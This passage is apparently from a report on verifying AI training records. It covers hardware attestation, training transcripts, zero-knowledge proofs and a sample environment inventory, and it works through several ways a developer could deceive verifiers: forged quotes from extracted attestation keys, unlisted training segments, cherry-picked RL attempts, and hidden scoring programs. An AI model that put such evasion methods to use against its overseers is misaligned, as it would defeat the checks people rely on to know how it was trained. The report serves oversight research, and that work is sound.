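A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers a way to run unapproved code and still learn which code ran. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with tasks or rewards. It belongs to the training host. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, describe how this works on Intel's SGX, which protects a single program:

1. The processor loads the program into protected memory and hashes it.
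2. The program runs. The operating system cannot read or change its memory, even if the machine's owner has altered that system.
3. The program passes the processor a digest of its results. The processor returns a signed statement, called a quote, that contains both the hash of the program and the digest of the results.
4. The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine Intel processor, then compares the program's hash with that of a program it has read.

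AIBoMGen controls the code before it runs, whereas a TEE identifies the code and leaves the verifier to judge it afterwards. The TEE's approach would close one of the gaps in SLSA provenance, because a verifier who has read the training program identified in the quote can tell whether it could have merely downloaded a finished checkpoint.

Atlas uses a different Intel technology, TDX, which puts a whole virtual machine inside the TEE. TDX stops the machine's operator from interfering but does not separate the programs inside from each other. If the calendar task's test script ran in the same virtual machine as the recorder, a malicious script might still reach the recorder's key. To prevent this, each environment would need its own virtual machine, much as on the redesigned platform.

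### How Atlas makes its record

Atlas covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It assumes that AI companies often rent their machines, and it places a monitoring program, called an "attestation client", with the firm that runs them. Before a job reads a file, the client has a verification service check who signed the file, whether its digest matches the expected value, and how earlier jobs produced it. Training then runs inside the TEE while the client monitors the weights and settings for changes.

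When the job ends, the client signs a record of it with a key that the TEE generated. The record includes the digests of all inputs and outputs, along with the hash of each input's own record. Anyone holding the final checkpoint can follow these hashes back through earlier jobs, a feature AIBoMGen does not yet have. A transparency service stores the records in a public log based on Sigstore's.

Spoczynski and colleagues treat the producer as a possible attacker, which SLSA does not. They expect some producers to want to avoid regulation or hide a vulnerability. These producers may "inaccurately declare their dependencies" or collude with the firm that runs the machines. Spoczynski and colleagues do trust the transparency service, the verifiers and the people who use the model.

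Atlas addresses dishonest producers in two sentences of its security analysis, which claim that the system tracks every dependency and that the log makes omissions detectable. This would work for files that pass through the monitored job. If the developer declared 850 environments and the TEE loaded 900, the two lists would differ. If training took place elsewhere, the verifier would find only a checkpoint with no history. Atlas lets each verifier decide how far back to look, so a careless one might accept the checkpoint. The paper describes no test in which a producer tried to hide something.

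The measurements are also limited. In two case studies, the team fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further for a particular task. One study used BERT, an older language model. The other used a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, and ran on Intel Xeon processors with two different base models. The team reports that Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all tests, mostly through writing the records, but gives no separate figures for the two studies. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut the delay by up to half. The team calls the performance tests preliminary and plans more.

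The team built the verification service into the attestation client to simplify the prototype. An independent verifier would have to run the service outside the client, because a developer who controlled the client could otherwise control the check too.

### Laminator and AICert

Laminator assumes even less trust than Atlas, because its model provider controls the whole computer except the TEE, including the operating system. The program inside the TEE trains the model and signs the training settings along with digests of the dataset, the model's design and the finished weights.

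This signing added at most 0.32% to the time of each training job. The baseline was the same job running inside the TEE, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the TEE itself. The models were small, with at most 14.7 million parameters, and ran on a CPU. A text classifier with about two million parameters took 59 hours to train.

With Laminator, a program in a TEE can also measure a secret dataset and sign only the result, which would be useful for environment records. Duddu and colleagues used this to measure the proportions of men and women in a dataset, with an overhead of 0.36% to 2.05%. A developer could have a TEE count how many of its 900 environments give the model access to a browser, and sign the count together with the digest of the inventory. A regulator would get the number without seeing the 80 environments that the developer regards as trade secrets. This works only for properties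 that a program can measure, and programs cannot yet measure whether an environment rewards cheating.

Laminator can also sign each of a model's answers, so that customers who use the model over the internet can check that the answer came from the recorded weights. Without this check, a developer could finish a fully recorded run, secretly train the model on another 50 environments, and sell access to the new version.

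Creating a new hardware signature for every answer added 39% to 3,955% to the response time. The percentages were high because the test models answered so quickly. Duddu and colleagues therefore propose having the TEE certify an ordinary signing key once, then using that key to sign each answer. In their tests, this method added 17% to 117%. Much of the remaining added time was spent hashing the model again for each answer, which a real service could presumably do once.

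AICert, from the French company Mithril Security, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores hashes of the software a machine loads. On a rented cloud machine, the cloud provider supplies a virtual TPM. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert stores hashes of the inputs in the TPM, fine-tunes the model, adds hashes of the outputs, and requests a signed copy of the whole set from the cloud provider.

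Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* lists proving that a model "was not trained on copyrighted" data as one use of AICert. As the page acknowledges, the certificate can support that claim only if somebody examines the data. AICert fine-tunes an existing model, so somebody would also have to know what data that model was previously trained on. The page warns against using AICert in production and lists GPU support as still to come.

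The four systems differ mainly in whom a verifier has to trust:

| System | What makes the record | Whom the verifier has to trust | Training it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Software on an outside platform | The platform's operator | Approved TensorFlow jobs |
| Atlas | A monitoring program, with a TEE | Intel, the transparency service, and whoever has physical access to the machines | Any job that its operator connects to the system |
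| Laminator | The training program, inside a TEE | Intel, and those who certify programs and datasets | Any program that a certifier has approved |
| AICert | Software on a rented machine with a TPM | The cloud provider and Mithril Security's software | Fine-tuning with one open-source tool, Axolotl |

### TEEs on graphics processors

Companies train large models on GPUs, so a TEE that covers only the CPU leaves most of the computation outside it. Atlas protects data moving between the CPU and GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues identify limited support for GPU attestation as a gap. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 had the first widely sold GPU-based TEE, but it left the GPU's own memory and the fast links between GPUs unprotected. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both.

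In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a machine with eight Blackwell GPUs, switching protection on and off. They trained two models of just over 40 billion parameters, thousands of times larger than Laminator's. Protection reduced training performance by 10% to 13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. It reduced performance by only about 1% to 3% when they ran a finished model with well-configured software.

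That would add more than $10 million to a $100 million training run. A developer might accept this cost if a regulator required it but would be unlikely to volunteer. The figures come from Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and cover a single machine. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which a run on thousands of GPUs would depend on, or how long attestation takes. They also assumed the hardware was secure.

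Their tests also showed that, in protected mode, Nvidia disables the tools that trace GPU activity to prevent them from leaking the contents of the GPU's memory. This stops a cloud provider from spying on its customer, but it would also stop an inspector from watching the run from outside. The recorder therefore has to be part of the protected software from the start, and the verifier has to read that software to know what the recorder leaves out.

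Other researchers avoid putting the training itself inside a TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training in a TEE as often impractical, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes TEE support on GPUs and similar chips as inconsistent. In both designs, the heavy computation runs on ordinary hardware, and a CPU's TEE checks it by re-running samples.

Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, announced a conference talk for 6 October about a working system that combines SLSA, Sigstore and hardware attestation for AI models. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the system detected stages that were unverified or ran in the wrong order.

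### When the developer owns the machines

TEEs became popular as a way for customers to use rented computers without trusting the cloud provider's software. Atlas assumes the same setting and does not try to defend against physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use. This simplification is reasonable for a rented machine, because the customer never enters the building and a cloud provider caught opening servers to steal secrets would lose other customers.

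A leading AI developer may own its data centres. If it wants to deceive a verifier, its engineers can open the cases and attach probes to the memory, and they can spend months on this with nobody there to stop them. Atlas's threat model allows for the producer colluding with the firm that runs the machines, which here is the same company, but it rules out this kind of physical access.

The most valuable thing to steal would be an attestation key, which the processor uses to sign its quotes. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked key would undermine the attestations, and they leave its protection to the chip makers. Researchers with physical access to servers have since extracted such keys from some current processors. A developer with such a key could train on all 900 environments outside the TEE, then sign a quote stating that an approved program had trained the model on 850. Intel's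 certificate for the key would be genuine, so a remote verifier would not detect the fraud.

Verifiers could accept quotes only from registered processors in guarded buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, bases its system on moving AI chips into monitored facilities, with measures such as on-site inspectors and audits of declared training runs. Guards and cameras would make it much harder to attach a probe unseen. The chips could also be made more resistant to tampering, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that high standards of physical security "could take several years" to achieve.

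A monitored building would also need a record of every chip that belongs in it. TEEs sign statements only about jobs that ran inside them, so a developer could still run the other 50 environments on unregistered GPUs in another building.

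## Training transcripts: checking a record by repeating part of the work

AIBoMGen and Atlas record training while it happens, so a developer can avoid both by training on machines they do not cover. A verifier checks a training transcript after the training is done. The developer keeps enough material for the verifier to repeat parts of the run and compare the results with the developer's account. Proposals of this kind assume that the developer will lie if it expects not to be caught.

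Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that governments use transcripts to enforce rules on large training runs and to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The scheme builds on proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model. In proof of learning, the likely forger is a thief who has only the finished model. An evasive developer is harder to guard against because it knows the model's true history and may use more computing power to forge a transcript than it used for the training.

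### What a transcript contains

A transcript in Shavit's scheme has three parts:

- the settings needed to repeat the run, including the random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices;
- the training data, in the order in which the model saw it;
- checkpoints saved at intervals during the run.

SLSA provenance identifies its inputs by digest, which lets a verifier recognise them but not run them. A transcript contains the inputs themselves, which a developer may be unwilling to hand over. In Shavit's scheme, the developer therefore submits only hashes at first. The developer later loads the full transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a group of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier's programs run there and report whether the hashes match and the checks succeed. Having already submitted the hashes, the developer cannot rewrite the transcript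 after learning which parts the verifier will examine.

Storage is one of the main costs, since each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. Repeating part of the training also costs money, and Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% surcharge much more readily than a 20% one.

### Repeating one segment

A verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, have the verifier repeat only some segments, where a segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next. To check the seventh segment, the verifier loads checkpoint 6, trains it on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint 7:

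error = distance(repeated 7, reported 7) ÷ average of distance(repeated 7, 6) and distance(reported 7, 6)

An exact match gives an error of zero. The division adjusts for how far the weights moved during the segment. Even two honest runs end in slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept any error below a chosen tolerance.

Since retraining is expensive, Choi and colleagues also devised a cheap test for every segment. Language models briefly memorise what they have just seen. The test measures this with the loss, a number that is high when a model predicts a text badly:

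memorisation of an example = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

This number usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the example. If the developer made up the checkpoint, the jump will be missing. Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

A cleverer developer might write a different history that really does lead to the same weights, for example by claiming that the run started from weights that were almost finished. To prevent this, the verifier requires the developer to compute its random seed from the data:

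seed = H(H(d<sub>1</sub>) ‖ H(d<sub>2</sub>) ‖ … ‖ H(d<sub>n</sub>) ‖ r)

H is a hash function, each d is one training example, and r is a short number that the developer may choose. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one example would produce a completely different order, which would not match what the checkpoints had memorised.

### Four false histories of a GPT-2 run

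The main experiments used GPT-2, an early language model, in a version with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated developers who lied about such a run:

| False claim | How the team simulated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs were one | Switched to a second run after the ninth checkpoint | Detected: the weights jumped, and the later checkpoints had not memorised the earlier data |
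| Invented checkpoints were real | Trained to the fifth checkpoint, then calculated steps in a straight line to a final one | Detected by the memorisation test on 1% of the data |
| The list of data was complete | Added 50% more web text, or 5% of code from GitHub, to one segment | Missed by the memorisation test; detected by a large change in weights and by retraining |
| The model saw all the listed data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Flagged by a memorisation test on 1% of the data; retraining could confirm it |

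The third case resembles listing 850 environments out of 900. The memorisation test failed because the verifier cannot test examples it does not have. But retraining the affected segment revealed the GitHub code, even though it made up only about 0.3% of the whole run's data.

The verifier still has to choose which segment to repeat. It can look for segments where the weights change suspiciously fast, which may reveal undeclared data concentrated in a few places. Data spread over the whole run won't stand out this way, but a randomly chosen segment will probably contain some of it. Choi and colleagues admit that a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments could escape both checks.

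They list other ways to cheat that their tests do not catch, such as making small edits to the weights to insert a backdoor. A developer might also use a lower learning rate than it reports, which would shrink a suspicious change in weights. They call their tests heuristics and an "opening proposal", and do not claim to have proved them secure.

### How many segments to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the listed segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, so:

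probability of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of segments are false (f = 1%) and the verifier checks 300 segments (n = 300), the probability of finding at least one false segment is about 95%. The length of the list hardly affects this probability. Checking 300 segments covers 3% of a list of 10,000 and only 0.03% of a list of a million, yet the probability is about 95% for both. But if only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks find a false one about 3% of the time, and the verifier would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95%.

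The formula assumes that checking a false segment always detects it. If the tolerance is so loose that half of the false segments pass, the chance that 300 checks detect at least one falls from 95% to about 78%. The verifier must also choose the segments after the developer has committed to the list, because otherwise the developer could falsify only the segments that will not be checked.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies random checks to single updates, the small adjustments to the weights that make up a segment. A program running alongside training fingerprints the weights before and after each update and adds the results to a signed chain of records. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. If the developer inserts an undeclared update between two records, the fingerprint at the end of one will not match the fingerprint at the start of the next. If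 the developer instead hides extra data inside a declared update, the program may repeat that update. By the formula above, a developer that falsified 300 updates would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection.

The method worked on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and added at most 19% to the training time. Liu and Sharma report that it almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. It also caught added data that the 2023 memorisation test could not reliably detect.

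The part of the system most vulnerable to an evasive developer is the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make it hard to alter, and they call it an "engineering assumption" that the developer cannot forge or modify the program. That assumption may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, their main use for the system, but a large AI company could assign a team of engineers to break the disguise. Liu and Sharma's formal proofs assume a stronger method of attestation than the one in their practical system.

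### Segments that nobody listed

Random checks can only cover segments on the list. If a developer files an accurate transcript of a run on 850 environments, all 300 checks will pass, whatever it did with the other 50.

Whether the verifier can find the missing training depends on where it took place. If the developer trained the same model on the 50 environments halfway through the recorded run, the next listed segment would start from weights that the previous one did not produce. The record would then contain a false segment, like the join between the two GPT-2 runs. Only a few segments would be affected, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends running tests that need little compute on all segments to catch joined runs.

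As with SLSA provenance, a verifier could find training hidden in the starting checkpoint only with records going back to random initial weights. For most reinforcement learning, those records would have to include pretraining, the much larger run on text from a large part of the internet. The verifier could find training hidden after the last recorded checkpoint only by comparing that checkpoint with the model in use.

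If the developer trains a separate model on the 50 environments, the transcript does not show that training. Shavit proposes collecting evidence from the chips. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a copy of the weights in memory and record its hash, at random times so that the developer could not swap in false weights beforehand. Inspectors would examine a random selection of chips and demand a transcript for each hash they found. They would also need a register of who owned which chips.

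The same sampling formula gives the number of inspections, where f is now the share of chips that hold a revealing hash. In one of Shavit's examples, a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations occupies 314 Nvidia H100 chips for a year, and its owner has 100,000 such chips. If each chip saves its weights about once every ten days, about 95% of those 314 will have a recent hash, so f is about 0.3%. Inspectors would need to examine about 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding the run within 30 days of its end.

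Smaller runs need far more inspections. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which would occupy only ten of those chips for a year, the figure rises to 24,300, almost a quarter of the stock. Training on 50 environments could well be smaller still. Shavit says the scheme does not cover small-scale training, including fine-tuning existing models. It also cannot yet distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

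An auditor could also look for traces in the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests whether a developer used a particular task in reinforcement learning. The auditor needs the model's weights and a copy of the task, but no training logs. Tasks that the model could already do leave only weak traces, but a regulator would most want to find the tasks that changed the model. A vendor could supply copies of the tasks it sold to the developer, but the auditor couldn't test for tasks that the developer built in secret, because the auditor would have no copies of them.

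### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) claims that re-running parts of training in a trusted data centre would allow "verification of practically all properties of a training run". It rates the feasibility of checking transcripts as medium and expects the necessary work to take one to three years. But Choi and colleagues say their protocol "does not apply to online or reinforcement learning". The protocol's random seed depends on all the training data, and most of the data in reinforcement learning does not exist when the run begins. For the calendar task, a developer can commit in advance to the task's files, but not to the thousand attempts the model will make.

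The attempts themselves are hard to repeat because a language model picks each token at random, weighted by probability. In one attempt at the calendar task it may open the leap-year function first, and in another it may start by running the tests, after which the two attempts have little in common. Saving the random seed helps only if the model computes the same probabilities the second time, since even a tiny difference can change which token it picks.

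Such differences are common because computers round their results. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among many cores, and *Verde* (2025) explains that GPUs with different numbers of cores may add the parts in a different order. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also points to unspecified details of rounding inside Nvidia's chips.

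Different types of GPU can generate different random numbers from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a test that used one seed to generate a list of random integers on each of several types. The lists were identical up to a length of 40,960, but at 40,961 an older GPU produced a different list from the rest.

Researchers have made progress on the numerical problem. The 2024 project replicated training runs between every pair of three GPU types, and *Verde* includes a library that fixes the order of operations on all hardware. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact repetition remains difficult on systems built for speed and can add to the cost. It instead compares the gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) and accepts small differences, up to a limit based on the harmless variation it measures. A developer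 could try to hide a small amount of cheating within that limit.

Large reinforcement-learning runs also divide the work between machines that generate attempts and machines that update the weights. According to *Gumbel Substitution* (2026), generating attempts took 80% to 84% of the GPUs in some recent large runs. The two groups of machines don't have to wait for each other, so an attempt may come from a checkpoint that is already several updates old. The order in which attempts arrive depends on each machine's speed. To repeat the run exactly, a verifier would need to know which checkpoint produced each attempt and which update used it. When outsiders own the machines, as in the training of the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2, even the developer may not know which checkpoint a machine used.

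Outside services may have changed too. A vendor that hosted 120 of the developer's environments may have altered or closed them before the verifier repeats the work, and the grading model called "latest" may be a newer one. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) treats the random seed, model version and tool responses as part of the record of such a workflow. Its verifier accepts a repeated result that is close enough to the original, using a measure and a limit fixed in advance. "Close enough" seems hard to define for the calendar task, where two correct repairs may share almost no code.

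### Keeping the attempts and repeating only the updates

A verifier can avoid many of these difficulties by reusing saved attempts instead of repeating them. The developer saves each attempt in full, including the model's input, the tokens it sampled, the tool outputs and the score. It hashes these records as training proceeds and deposits the hashes with an outside party. To check a chosen segment, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, feeds in the saved attempts in their original order, repeats the updates, and compares the weights as before.

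*VST* (2026), a design for AI agents that search for trading signals, uses "replay" in this sense. It rebuilds an agent's actions from a log of prompts, tokens and probabilities, because running the agents again would give different results. The log is append-only, but *VST* does not claim that the log would reveal tampering, so a developer would have to add the hashes. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trains models on archived attempts, starting from the same model as the original run and making one update for each archived step. It studies training methods rather than verification, but it shows that researchers can keep the attempts and reuse them in order.

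The archive need not be very large. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at each of 900 environments, averaging 50,000 tokens per attempt. At eight bytes for each token and its probability, the archive would take 360 gigabytes, less than a fifth of a single two-terabyte checkpoint. Repeating only the updates also avoids most of the computation, which goes into generating the attempts.

The drawback of this saving is that the verifier never checks the larger part of the work. A successful repetition shows that these attempts, with these scores, turned checkpoint 6 into checkpoint 7, but not that the attempts came from the environments named in the records. The developer could train on a task that rewards breaking into servers and save the attempts under the digest of the calendar task, and the verifier would still reproduce the updates exactly.

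Someone who read those attempts would notice that they had nothing to do with leap years, so a crude substitution is risky. The verifier could also run the calendar task's test script on the files the model left behind and check whether it gives the recorded score. If the record names the checkpoint that made the attempt, the verifier could calculate how likely that checkpoint was to choose those tokens. An attempt full of very unlikely tokens probably came from somewhere else.

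Selection is harder to detect. A model might make 10,000 attempts at the calendar task and, in some of the successful ones, also read files outside its container. The developer could keep those attempts and a suitable number of failures, and discard the rest. Every saved attempt would be genuine and correctly scored, but together they would teach the model to read files outside its container, even though the test script in the inventory rewards only the repaired calendar. To catch this, the verifier would need all the attempts to be counted by a machine that the developer does not control, such as an independent host for the environments or a machine whose records a TEE signs.

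Saved attempts can also appear in a transcript as ordinary text, which hides their origin. A developer could run its 50 secret environments, collect the successful attempts, and list them as examples for the model to imitate. The transcript would then contain all the training data and the verifier could repeat every update, but the transcript would not list the environments that produced the examples.

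### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data that went into it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model as described while keeping its weights and environments secret. The verifier would not have to repeat any training or trust the developer's hardware.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to prove that a finished model came from a public starting model, through a declared training method, using only data from a committed list. The list, or manifest, is a Merkle tree of hashes covering the data's sources, licences and preparation. The system proves each update separately and combines the proofs into one for the whole run. Every update from the public model to the finished one needs a proof, so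 the system can rule out secret training between the two, which random checks cannot do.

The method also enforces quotas on how much data may come from each source. Like Laminator's signed measurements, a quota could show a regulator that browser tasks made up no more than, say, 5% of the training data without revealing the tasks. This would work only if someone trustworthy had decided which tasks counted as browser tasks.

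To limit the computation required, Akgül and colleagues cover only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving time per update and a final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to check. These figures need independent confirmation, both because they are the team's own and because the paper includes several paragraphs on Wi-Fi sensing that seem out of place.

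Other systems indicate how the computation required depends on model size and on what the proof covers. *VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves LoRA updates. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove only how a finished model performs, and compare the computation this requires with that of Kaizen, an earlier system that proves ordinary training.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
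|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA update on a single example | Language models, 3 billion to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's score on a 512-token text | Language models, 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 18,000 training steps, as many as in the GPT-2 run, would take about 184 days for a model less than a tenth of GPT-2's size. *VeriLoRA* is much faster relative to model size, but proving the run with 900,000 attempts would still take about three and a half years on one GPU if each attempt took 122 seconds. Many GPUs could share that work, but the estimate is for a model with 3 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger.

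Liang and colleagues call proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models, and *OVIG* likewise describes current systems as too costly for routine use. However, Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang whose title states that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible.

Even a proof that took little computation would have the same problem as the saved attempts. These systems cover the updates to the weights, but not the calendar task's container, the shell commands that the model ran there or the test script that scored the result. A proof could therefore show that the developer trained on a record with a certain hash, but the record could still have come from a different environment. Extending the proof to everything inside the container would add a great deal of computation, and no proof could cover a vendor's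 server that the developer cannot see into.

*zkLLMPoT* describes a way to test a model without using its training history. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. Liang and colleagues estimated the proving times by adding up measurements of separate operations, not by timing a complete proof.

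An auditor with a copy of a suspected task could use this method to check whether the model predicts the task's text unusually well, which would suggest that the developer trained on it. A score no better than expected would not rule out such training, because reinforcement learning rewards what a model does in a task and may barely improve its ability to predict the task's wording.

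## A sample environment record and what an evasive developer could leave out

None of the standards or prototypes described so far has a ready-made format for reinforcement-learning environments, but a developer could assemble a record from their parts. The example below is hypothetical. It covers one run, R7, which trains checkpoint C1 for 1,000 steps on three environments and produces checkpoint C2:

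- `calendar-repair`, a set of coding tasks that includes the calendar bug;
- `hotel-booking`, in which the model uses a browser to reserve rooms on a simulated travel site;
- `market-report`, in which the model researches a market on the live web and a second language model grades its report from a rubric.

### The record for run R7

The record is an in-toto statement with an invented predicate type. The example shortens the digests, and a real statement would have web addresses in its two type fields.

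```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{"name": "C2", "digest": {"sha256": "c2a9..."}}],
  "predicateType": "environment-inventory v1",
  "predicate": {
    "run": "R7",
    "startingCheckpoint": "c17e...",
    "checkpointAtStep600": "b604...",
    "trainingCode": "7d30...",
    "samplingWeights": "e8f2...",
    "attemptLog": "3fd5...",
    "environments": [
      {"name": "calendar-repair", "version": 3, "steps": "1-600",
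       "image": "41aa...", "tasks": "90c3...", "scoring": "5e20..."},
      {"name": "calendar-repair", "version": 4, "steps": "601-1000",
       "image": "41aa...", "tasks": "90c3...", "scoring": "9b77..."},
      {"name": "hotel-booking", "version": 1, "steps": "1-1000",
       "image": "d816...", "tasks": "2c4b...", "scoring": "a0e9..."},
      {"name": "market-report", "version": 2, "steps": "1-1000",
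       "image": "68f7...", "tasks": "b35d...", "scoring": "17c2..."}
    ]
  }
}
```

Some developers already store environments in a form that would suit such a record. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes an open registry that keeps each environment outside the training code as a separate, versioned Python module, with dependencies that a developer can pin to exact versions. A task set may contain thousands of files, but a single digest can represent them all. To do this for large models, CoSAI recommends hashing each file, listing the hashes in a manifest, and computing a root hash for the whole collection.

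The record includes the training code because it may compute some of the reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter language model in 147 environments to work in teams of agents. The training software subtracted points for malformed or failed tool calls, and for using fewer agents than the team's budget allowed. Someone who read only the environments' scoring programs would have missed these penalties.

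Sampling weights determine how often the model practises in each environment, and they can change at every step. In the Avalon run, the software favoured environments where the model's rewards were changing fastest:

probability of environment i = e<sup>Q<sub>i</sub>/τ</sup> ÷ sum of e<sup>Q<sub>j</sub>/τ</sup> over all environments j

Q measures how fast an environment's rewards have recently been rising or falling, and τ, which was 0.1, controls how strongly the software favours the environments where they are changing fastest. Suppose Q is 0.3 for `calendar-repair`, 0.2 for `hotel-booking` and 0.1 for `market-report`. The model then makes about 67%, 24% and 9% of its attempts in them, respectively. If Q for `market-report` later rises to 0.3, its share rises to 42%, although nobody has edited a setting. The `samplingWeights` digest therefore has to cover a log of the weights at each step,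 because an inspector could not work out what the model practised from the formula alone.

The attempt log is useful for a similar reason. The Avalon environments contained 2,201,439 tasks, but the model trained on only 30,509 of them, about 1.4%. An inspector who picked tasks at random from the full sets would mostly read tasks the model never attempted.

### A new version in mid-run

Suppose the team discovers at step 600 that the scoring program for `calendar-repair` gives full marks to some broken repairs, then corrects the program and continues the run. The record lists the environment twice, with the same image and tasks but different scoring digests. It also lists the checkpoint at step 600, so an inspector can see which version the run used before and after the fix.

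Real runs change much more often than this. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during a run of only 200 steps. They also added environments late in the run as other groups released them. A record written on the first day would have been badly out of date by the last, even though they had nothing to hide.

The boundary at step 600 is also less exact than it appears in the record. In the Avalon run, an attempt could begin under one version of the model and finish several updates later. An attempt that started with version 3 of `calendar-repair` might finish at step 603, after version 4 came into use. Each line of the attempt log should therefore include the digest of the environment version that scored the attempt and the steps at which the attempt began and the model learned from it. Otherwise a developer could blame almost any mismatch near a boundary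 on an attempt that finished late.

### Committing now and opening later

The developer may not want to publish `hotel-booking`, which it regards as a trade secret. It can instead publish a commitment, a digest that fixes the contents without revealing them:

commitment = H(r ‖ contents)

H is again a hash function, and r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret. When an inspector asks to see the environment, the developer provides r and the files, and the inspector checks that they produce the published commitment.

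The random number r prevents others from identifying an item by guessing. Without it, a competitor that had bought `calendar-repair` from the same vendor could hash its own copy, find the digest in the developer's record, and learn that the developer had trained on it. The developer should use a new r for each item so that opening one commitment doesn't expose the others. A Merkle tree, like the one in a transparency log, can combine all the commitments into a single published hash.

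The developer can still delete the files after committing to them. A rule that relied on commitments would have to treat a failure to open one as a violation, or require the developer to leave an encrypted copy of the files with a third party. The inspector also needs proof of when the developer made the commitment, which an independent log can supply.

### Inputs that a digest cannot pin

A digest identifies a fixed set of bytes, but some training inputs are services that can respond differently each time. The image digest for `market-report` covers the browser but not the web pages it loads. The Avalon agents also had web search and page-fetching tools, and another company's model, GLM-5.2, graded the tasks that used rubrics.

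| Input | What the developer can record | What an inspector still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Live website | A copy of every page the model received | What the site would have returned to a different request |
| Remote tool | Every request and reply | Which program produced the reply |
| Scoring model behind an interface | The model's name, the rubric, each report and its score | Whether the provider changed the model during the run |
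| Tasks generated during the run | The generator's digest and a digest of each task as it appears | Which other tasks the generator could have produced |

If the developer can obtain the scoring model's weights, it would do better to run the model itself and record a digest of the weights. The provider could also sign each score together with a digest of the model that produced it, much as Laminator signs a model's answers. A name alone, such as "GLM-5.2", would give an inspector neither a digest nor a signature to check.

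Generated tasks are harder to record. If the generator is an ordinary program, its digest and random seed may be enough to recreate the tasks. But if a language model writes new calendar bugs after seeing which ones the trained model fails to fix, recreating them poses the same difficulties as repeating the trained model's attempts, so the developer would have to save every task.

These logs record what happened, but they are only as trustworthy as the machine that writes them.

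### Misleading contents under a correct digest

An evasive developer could file a complete and accurate record for R7 and still mislead a reader about what an environment rewards. For example, it could hide a second scoring program in a file of "sample data", as in the XZ attack. Once the developer opened the commitment, an inspector could check for this by running the tasks on a copy of the training host and comparing the scores with those in the attempt log.

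The log makes this search easier than finding hidden behaviour in software generally. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the verifier only has to check that hidden behaviour did not occur often on the inputs the developer used, not that a program is harmless for every possible input. If 2% of the logged attempts at the calendar task got their points from a second scoring program, an honest re-scoring of a few hundred attempts would probably find some whose scores did not match. The developer could also deposit the files for later study, and would then have to worry about future inspection methods as well as today's.

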